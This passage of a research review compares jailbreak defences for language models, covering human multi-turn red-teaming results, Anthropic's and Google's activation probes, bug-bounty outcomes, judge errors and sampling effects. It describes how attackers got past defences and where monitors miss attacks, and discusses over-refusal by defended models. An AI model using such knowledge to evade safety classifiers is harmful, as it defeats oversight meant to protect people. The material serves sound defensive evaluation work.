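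ACT is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that fixed training data can't work. It trains on fixed pairs of prompts, yet it resisted most attacks from the adaptive attacker that Shah and colleagues trained. But that attacker was probably weaker than the one that broke circuit breakers, which had at least 160 attempts at each request instead of 40 and had read a description of the defence.

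## Human red-teaming and deployed systems

In 2024, experienced human attackers using only a chat window got past circuit breakers on about half of harmful requests. They got past every other defence in the same test more often, including the only one trained purely on output text. AI companies have since added probes to some of their products, and the best-supported reason for using probes is that they take little compute.

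### Human attackers in long conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues had professional red-teamers attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B. Nearly all the attackers had tested at least three leading language models before their release. They worked through 240 HarmBench requests in a chat interface, with no access to weights, activations or token probabilities, and they couldn't write the opening of the model's reply. They could continue a conversation for any number of turns and choose between three temperature settings.

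Each attacker had 30 minutes per request. If the first attacker got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that human reviewers had accepted, so the final success rates are probably somewhat low.

Three of the defences were circuit breakers, LAT and Cygnet. The fourth, DERTA, is a form of refusal training that teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

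| Attack | Circuit breakers | LAT | Cygnet | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 87.9 |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 35.0 |

Cygnet's automated scores come from its developers' own tests of fewer attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

The defences that use or perturb activations held up better than DERTA. With 240 requests, the 36-point gap between circuit breakers and DERTA is far too large to be chance. But DERTA was a weak baseline, since the automated attacks alone broke it on 68.3% of requests. The study left out defences trained against a particular attack, such as R2D2, and it predates methods that train a model to reason about safety. LAT also measures its loss on text, so its 12.5-point lead over DERTA is weak evidence about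 the value of a loss on activations.

The red-teamers did not attack the original Llama-3-8B under the same rules, so it is hard to say how much any of the defences helped. One red-teamer thought the LAT model was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3. In a later study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), automated multi-turn attacks with ten harmful objectives succeeded 54.2% of the time against circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original, undefended model.

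That result also suggests that these defences are weaker in long conversations, whoever conducts them. In the human study, about 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. Li and colleagues point out that refusal training often uses single-turn conversations, and that developers may not have designed these defences with longer ones in mind.

The attackers' survey comments suggest that they started with circuit breakers and then moved on to DERTA, Cygnet and LAT, so they had more practice by the time they reached the later defences. This may explain part of circuit breakers' lead over Cygnet and LAT, but it can't explain why DERTA did worse than the two defences attacked after it.

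The red-teamers broke Cygnet on 169 of the 240 requests, the most surprising result because Cygnet had done better than circuit breakers alone in automated tests. Cygnet's own chat site ends the conversation as soon as the model detects harmful content, but the programming interface that the red-teamers used let them continue. All 169 successes came before the site would have ended the conversation, and continuing past that point added another 17. The order of testing and a difference in system prompts may each have worsened Cygnet's result. Still, Hughes and colleagues also found Cygnet much weaker once they had adjusted their attack to it, so its near-perfect scores on automated attacks were a poor guide to its robustness.

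The red-teamers also commented on what the defences were like to use. Once a model with circuit breakers had produced gibberish, it did not recover, so attackers had to restart the conversation. Some thought the model was reacting more to particular terms than to the conversation's meaning. If they were right, the defence had learned something shallower than the harmful internal states its developers were targeting. One red-teamer complained that even a general question about doctors could end in gibberish, although that comment mentions virology and may concern a different model in the study. Another would not have wanted to use any of the defended models because they were all too cautious. These comments are anecdotal, but they describe drawbacks that success rates don't measure.

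### From text classifiers to a probe

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers read only text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to screen prompts and answers for dangerous weapons information. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without them.

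This is a large measured gain over safety training alone, but the classifiers don't use the model's activations. They also needed 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses the guarded model's activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then made a probe the first stage of a full system.

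Their probe joins the activations from every layer at token t into one long vector, $\mathbf{h}_t$, and computes a score from it. During training, it averages the scores over the last M = 16 tokens and minimises a weighted loss:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{t-k}+b\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}\;\ell\big(y,\,\sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big)$$

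Here **w** and b are learned, and y is the label for the whole exchange, near 1 for harmful and near 0 for harmless. The function σ turns the score into a probability, ℓ penalises a wrong prediction, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens.

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the label describes the complete exchange. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would train the probe to flag that beginning. The weights address this by making tokens that look harmless count for little in the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty.

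### The probe compared with text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two separate text classifiers, the larger fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller from an internal model about a third of that size. The test data were roughly 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers who had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

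About 1.4% of attacks on the probe succeeded. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the Haiku classifier, while probes that read fewer layers did worse. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which a false-positive limit based on general conversations doesn't capture.

The test was static. If the red-teamers had been working against text classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier programmes, the data would also favour the probe.

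The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe also worked well when combined with a text classifier. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges by suspiciousness less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which suggests that the probe and the text classifiers tend to miss different attacks. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores had the lowest attack success rate of any pair, well below that of either one alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

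The result may mean that activations contain signs of harm that text doesn't. It could also be because the probe reads a different and presumably larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and benefits from what that model understands. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would help separate the two explanations. Cunningham and colleagues had built one to label the probe's training data but didn't include it in the comparison.

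### Red-teaming the full system

In the production version, a probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

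Anthropic also offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for attacks that worked on eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They compare four systems, the first three of which use only text classifiers:

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
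|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-stage text system, red-teamers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would have a 48% chance of finding one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of related queries, so the real uncertainty is larger.

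Between the tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for attacks that work across many questions, and used the classifiers to guard different Claude models. The data therefore support the more modest conclusion that adding the probe cut the system's compute use about eightfold without any visible loss of robustness.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme had not found a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage text system either, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. A similar effort might succeed against the final system.

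Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues found to 0.05% for the new system. In the paper's own comparison, the drop is about a third, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two-stage text system refused even less than the one with the probe.

Anthropic also writes that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate internal representations. The static test doesn't measure this. Adaptive attacks have beaten other detectors that read activations, including JBShield, so the claim needs a test in which attackers target the probe itself.

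### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google now also runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, informed by the work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

A simple linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short harmful passage barely changes that average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose looks for the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens instead:

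$$f = \max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token j, and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token counts. The full probe uses ten sets of these scores and weights.

The researchers compared their probes with Gemini models that they had prompted, but not fine-tuned, to classify the same requests. The table gives error rates in per cent:

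| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly written jailbreaks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless security requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 11.4 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
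| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 6.7 |

The selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks but missed about twice as many of the newly written ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these in a single attempt, one for each harmful request, without feedback from the probe. An attacker who could adapt to the probe would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

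The probes also did worse on multi-turn attacks, which were very effective against circuit breakers and LAT. The selected probe missed 26.3% of these attacks, while Flash missed 13.5%.

The probe is again far cheaper to run than the language models, by a factor of more than 10,000. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%. The researchers' weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending only the uncertain 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Both companies thus settled on much the same arrangement, in which a cheap probe runs first, followed by a slower language model.

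Other evidence on deployment is thinner. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Claude Opus 5 uses the same two-stage design to block cyber misuse. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied ways to improve on simple probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, but they did not describe a product. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the systems that OpenAI described for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025 began with a fast classifier that identifies the topic of a conversation.

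### Separating the layers

It is hard to compare interpretability with behavioural safety training on a deployed model, because the model normally has both. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring as separate layers against cyber misuse. It also set the classifiers to block more borderline requests than on earlier models. If an attack fails, any of these layers may be responsible, and a stricter threshold can lower the attack success rate without improving the detector.

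Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of a single layer when they tested a model with and without their classifiers, but those classifiers work on text rather than the model's activations. Anthropic and Google compare their probes mainly with other classifiers. To measure what a probe adds to safety training, a developer would have to run fresh attacks against the same model with the probe on and off. To decide between adding a probe and doing more safety training, the developer would also need a version of the model with stronger training and no probe.

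Even if probes clearly performed better, that would not show that explaining jailbreaks helps to stop them. Anthropic trained its probe on examples labelled by a text classifier, without having to identify a refusal direction or work out how an attack changes the model's activations. Google also automated the design of its probes, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to search through about 2,500 designs. The search was guided only by error rates on labelled prompts, and it closed roughly half the gap in test error between an ordinary attention probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible.

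## How scoring and sampling choices change the results

The scores for these defences depend on how many tries the attacker gets, which requests the researchers test and, unless people checked the answers by hand, an automated judge. Errors from these sources can be as large as the differences between defences' scores. Most of these errors would make any new defence look better than it is, but a few affect circuit breakers in particular, sometimes making them look worse.

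### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked jailbreak judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They used repeated plain requests, GCG, PAIR, the random-variation attack of Hughes and colleagues, and a stronger version of GCG by Geisler and colleagues, which uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. StrongREJECT screened the answers. People then rated only the flagged answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

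People rated only 1,437 of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged in this sample as harmful, or about 22%, so the rest were false positives. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

Four other judges then rated a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A stricter or looser threshold would not have fixed the poor results. For JailJudge on Llama, a standard measure of how well scores separate harmful from harmless answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

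The "coin flip" in the title applies only to answers that another judge had already flagged. That selection leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. If a model gives 900 plain refusals and 100 ambiguous answers, a judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall. This may be why other studies report better figures. For example, in a small comparison with human labels, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that HarmBench's judge was right 82.0% of the time and another judge, ShieldLM, 69.4%. But the ambiguous answers largely determine a defence's attack success rate, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still get that rate wrong.

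Judge errors can also reverse published comparisons. On the smallest Gemma model, the random-variation attack went from the highest attack success rate to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, some of which may have been harmful. Hughes and colleagues reviewed their flagged answers by hand, so the criticism applies less to their published figures than to studies that ran the same attack with only an automated judge.

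Adding more judges does not always make scoring more accurate. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which introduces a defence, found only moderate correlation between judges and therefore reports its results under several. This shows how much a result depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two models. The type of judge also matters. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that prompted chat models were easier to mislead than a classifier trained for the task.

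### When the ranking depends on the judge

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 fixed attack prompts on each of seven models and scored the answers in two ways. A rule-based judge counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 characters and none of the listed refusal phrases. A language model, Phi-4-14B, judged the content and could label an answer harmful or partially harmful. These are the resulting attack success rates, in per cent:

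| Model | Rule-based judge | Content judge, including partial harm | Content judge, fully harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6 | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2 | 20.0 | 2.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model under rule-based scoring but the second safest when responses were scored by content. The main reason was that the rules' list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama-3.1 often wrote curly ones. At least 49 of its 102 apparent jailbreaks were refusals that the rules failed to match. Excluding those 49, its jailbreak rate would be about 21%.

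The content judge is not a reliable standard either. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and a non-expert's preliminary check found much less harm than the judge did. The judge scored only the first 500 characters of each answer and was also one of the seven models tested.

Scoring responses with a list of refusal phrases could also bias a comparison against circuit breakers and in favour of refusal training. Refusal training teaches a model to use standard refusals, which are likely to match the list. A model with circuit breakers may write something useless that contains no refusal phrase, and this would count as a successful attack.

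### Two equal defences with different scores

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how judge errors change an attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = d\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true rate, d is the detection rate (the share of harmful answers that the judge flags), and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers that it flags).

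Suppose attacks truly succeed 10% of the time against each of two defences, and the judge detects 90% of harmful answers from both. Its false-alarm rate is 2% on answers from the first defence and 8% on answers from the second, perhaps because the second writes in an unusual style. The measured rates are

$$0.9\times0.1+0.02\times0.9=10.8\%, \qquad 0.9\times0.1+0.08\times0.9=16.2\%$$

The second defence looks half as vulnerable again as the first, although they are equally robust.

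Researchers can undo the error if they know d and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the standard correction, which in this notation is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}}-f}{d-f}$$

Correcting each defence's estimate with its own error rates returns both to 10%. Using the first defence's error rates for both saves labelling work but leaves the second estimate at 16.1%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that shared error rates can even reverse a comparison. In a test on biology exam questions, the difference between d and f for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, and using the same correction for both could give a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

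The error rates used for the correction also have to come from answers like those in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 37.9% and a miss rate of 16.4% on 859 labelled answers. With those rates, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured rate of 37.9%. The benchmark's eight models averaged only 11.1% on plain requests and 18.7% under attack, so applying the correction would produce negative attack success rates. The labelled answers must have been much harder to judge than the ones in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn that the errors may vary between attacks and systems.

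The error favours whichever defence makes a model's harmless answers easiest to recognise or its harmful answers hardest to recognise. Nothing in the formula favours interpretability-derived defences as a group.

### Scoring the broken text from circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are the defence most likely to have an unusual rate of false alarms from automated graders, because they can turn a harmful answer into gibberish partway through. The best evidence is a hand review by Hughes and colleagues, in which reviewers rejected the automated grader's verdict for 43% of flagged answers from the model with circuit breakers, 38% from Cygnet and 6% from ordinary Llama 3. Hughes and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they appear to be shares of flagged answers, since the team reviewed only those.

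After the review, the attack's success rate was 52% of requests against circuit breakers and 94% against undefended Llama. If each flagged request had one flagged answer, leaving the errors uncorrected would have raised these rates to about 91% and 100%, making circuit breakers seem almost useless.

Some of this might happen with any robust model, since false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when real successes are rare. But rarity can't fully explain it, because the attack succeeded on about 50% of requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro, almost the same as against circuit breakers, and reviewers rejected only 5% of the flags for Gemini. Something about the answers from circuit breakers evidently led the grader to flag them wrongly. The problem may not have been gibberish, since the common causes that Hughes and colleagues list include clarifying questions, attempts to decode the scrambled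 request and answers with too little detail, but not broken text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names circuit breakers as a likely further problem for judges but does not test them.

False alarms from the grader can also make a defence look better than it is. The attack moves on from a request once the grader flags an answer as a successful jailbreak. If a reviewer later overturns that judgement, the request counts as safe, although more tries might have succeeded. The 52% figure is therefore probably somewhat low for an attacker with 10,000 tries.

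Zou and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both checked verdicts by hand, so broken text probably does not explain the very low scores in the original study or the 100% in the re-test. Broken text is a bigger concern in studies that rely on automated judges alone. One remedy is to give it a separate label. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention* used two language models to grade 3,150 answers from Llama-3-8B as safe, unsafe or invalid. The two judges' totals for safe and unsafe answers each differed by less than 2%. They disagreed more about which answers were invalid, mostly in the languages where that label was common. In Swahili, one judge applied it 94 times and the other 71. People would therefore still need to check a sample of the broken answers.

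### How extra tries raise the score

Many attacks count as successful if any one of several tries works. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

One researcher could correctly report that attacks on a defence succeed for 5% of requests with one try each, while another could correctly report 64% with 20 tries each. A developer who tests a new defence with one try per request and compares it with a rival's score from a 20-try study would therefore seem to have made a large improvement, even if the two defences were equally strong.

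Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 that sampled many more answers for one attack than for the other. The first attack had a success rate of 89%, based on generating 392 answers per request and picking the one most likely to be harmful. The second, GCG, had a success rate of 31% with a single answer per request. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers very random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

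An attack's average success rate per try is not enough to predict its success over many tries, because the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 5% chance on each try, the attack will have succeeded on about 64% of requests after 20 tries. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but the attack will have succeeded on only about 44%. Researchers therefore need to measure success at several numbers of tries.

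More tries also produce more false alarms. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) checked the 20 hardest requests in its data and found that almost all the apparent jailbreaks were errors by the judge, which wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers. At that rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on about 76% of requests after 100 tries each.

Testing with few tries makes any new defence look stronger, whatever it is based on. Circuit breakers benefited from this in their original embedding test, and refusal training would benefit in the same way if a study tested it with only one answer per request.

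### What a score of zero allows

Some of the best results in these studies are zeros on about 100 requests, such as ACT's static score on Qwen3-8B. Suppose an attack fails on all of 98 requests. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate p is the value at which such a run of failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{98}=0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx3.7\%$$

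The defence could still fail on nearly 4% of similar requests. Attacks on a rival defence would have to succeed on at least six of 98 requests before a standard statistical test could show a difference between the two.

This calculation assumes that the judge detects every harmful answer. If it detects only half of them, the limit roughly doubles to 7.4%, and if its detection rate is unknown, there is no useful limit. A judged failure rate of zero gives no information about the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the answers, a point that *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes about software agents that handle transactions. The limit also applies only to the attack that the researchers ran. Human red-teamers, for example, often broke Cygnet despite its zero failure rates in automated tests.

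A result of zero successful attacks makes any defence with a small test set look stronger than the evidence supports. Such results are probably most misleading for newly proposed defences, because other researchers have not yet had time to attack them.

### Why over-refusal has to be equal

A model can become more robust to attacks just by refusing more requests, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against a model that wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests. If its developer programs it to also refuse a random quarter of all requests, the attack success rate falls to 15% and wrong refusals rise to about 29%.

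Studies often report both how many jailbreaks a defence blocks and how many harmless requests the model still answers, but this helps readers compare two defences only if one does better on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked more jailbreaks with BCT than with ACT but also answered fewer harmless requests, and those figures alone can't show which method recognises harm better. Some studies don't measure the effect on harmless requests. Niloy and Rahaman found that a reminder to refuse harmful requests cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral-7B, but they did not check how many harmless requests it made the model refuse.

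A better comparison would adjust each defence until both wrongly refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 5%, and then attack them. Developers can do this by changing a probe's threshold, the strength of steering, or the amount of training. Repeating the comparison at two or three refusal rates would show whether one defence is better when over-refusal must be very low and the other when more is acceptable.

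The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* found that text filters still flagged harmless historical and medical passages containing words such as "bomb". Researchers should also count every failure to help, including gibberish. Counting only refusal phrases would miss gibberish and understate how often circuit breakers fail on harmless requests, which is one of the few scoring errors that specifically favour them.

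Comparing defences that refuse ordinary requests at different rates can favour any defence that its developers apply strongly. In the original circuit breakers study, this difference helped R2D2, which refused more ordinary requests than circuit breakers did. Circuit breakers would probably have led by more if both had refused ordinary requests at the same rate.

### Tuning, shared requests and different base models

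Developers usually try many versions of a defence and publish the best. Suppose they train ten versions, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and test them on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 5.7% through luck alone. A defence with the same true rate but only one version would average 10%. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of requests and reporting its score on another. Zou and colleagues did keep separate validation and test requests, but both came from HarmBench, so their settings may still suit that benchmark better than others.

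Requests that appear in both the training and test data cause a similar problem. A model may have learned to refuse those particular requests without learning to refuse others of the same kind. Removing duplicates does not fully solve this, because a defence such as circuit breakers protects best against the categories of harm in its training data. A test with the same categories will make the defence look more effective than it is, even if no request appears in both sets. Harmless requests can overlap too, as they probably did when Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT on XSTest.

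The requests should also be clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that a published benchmark had labelled harmful and concluded that answering would clearly break the company's rules in only one case. On a test like that, a defence can improve its score by refusing requests it should answer.

Maple and colleagues try to limit overfitting by keeping their attacks secret. They also exclude from the test any model that they used to build the attacks, because an attack tuned on a model is likely to work unusually well against it. They discovered too late that one tested model, Qwen2.5-7B, had helped generate prompts for one of the attacks. They estimate that removing that attack would not have changed the model's grade.

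A defence can also benefit from a better starting model, as circuit breakers may have done in the comparisons with R2D2. Results on one base model may not carry over to another. DeepRefusal, for example, beat circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B but not on Mistral-7B.

All three problems can favour any new defence, because its developers usually choose the training data, settings and baselines. Interpretability-derived defences benefit more often here mainly because more of these studies introduce one. Testing ReFAT by removing the refusal direction favours ReFAT specifically, just as testing R2D2 with GCG favours R2D2.

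### A protocol for a fair comparison

No published comparison of the two kinds of defence avoids all these errors. One that did could follow six steps:

1. **Start from the same model.** Train each defence on the same requests, with the same budget for tuning. Include good refusal training and, for a defence based on an interpretability finding, a control that makes equally large random changes to the activations.
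2. **Separate the requests.** Use different harmful and harmless requests for training, choosing settings and testing, and include categories of harm in the test that none of the defences trained on.
3. **Match over-refusal.** Adjust the defences until they fail to help with the same share of harmless requests, count gibberish as a failure, and check that general ability is also similar.
4. **Attack each defence afresh.** Give the attackers the same access, computing power and number of tries, and let them adapt to each defence. Include attacks that neither defence trained on, and report success after one, ten and 100 tries.
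5. **Check the judge separately for each defence.** Have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers as harmful, harmless or invalid. Correct each score with that defence's own error rates.
6. **Test enough requests.** Telling a true rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 requests per defence for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the judge is unreliable. Train each defence several times with different random seeds, and report the uncertainty in the difference between them.
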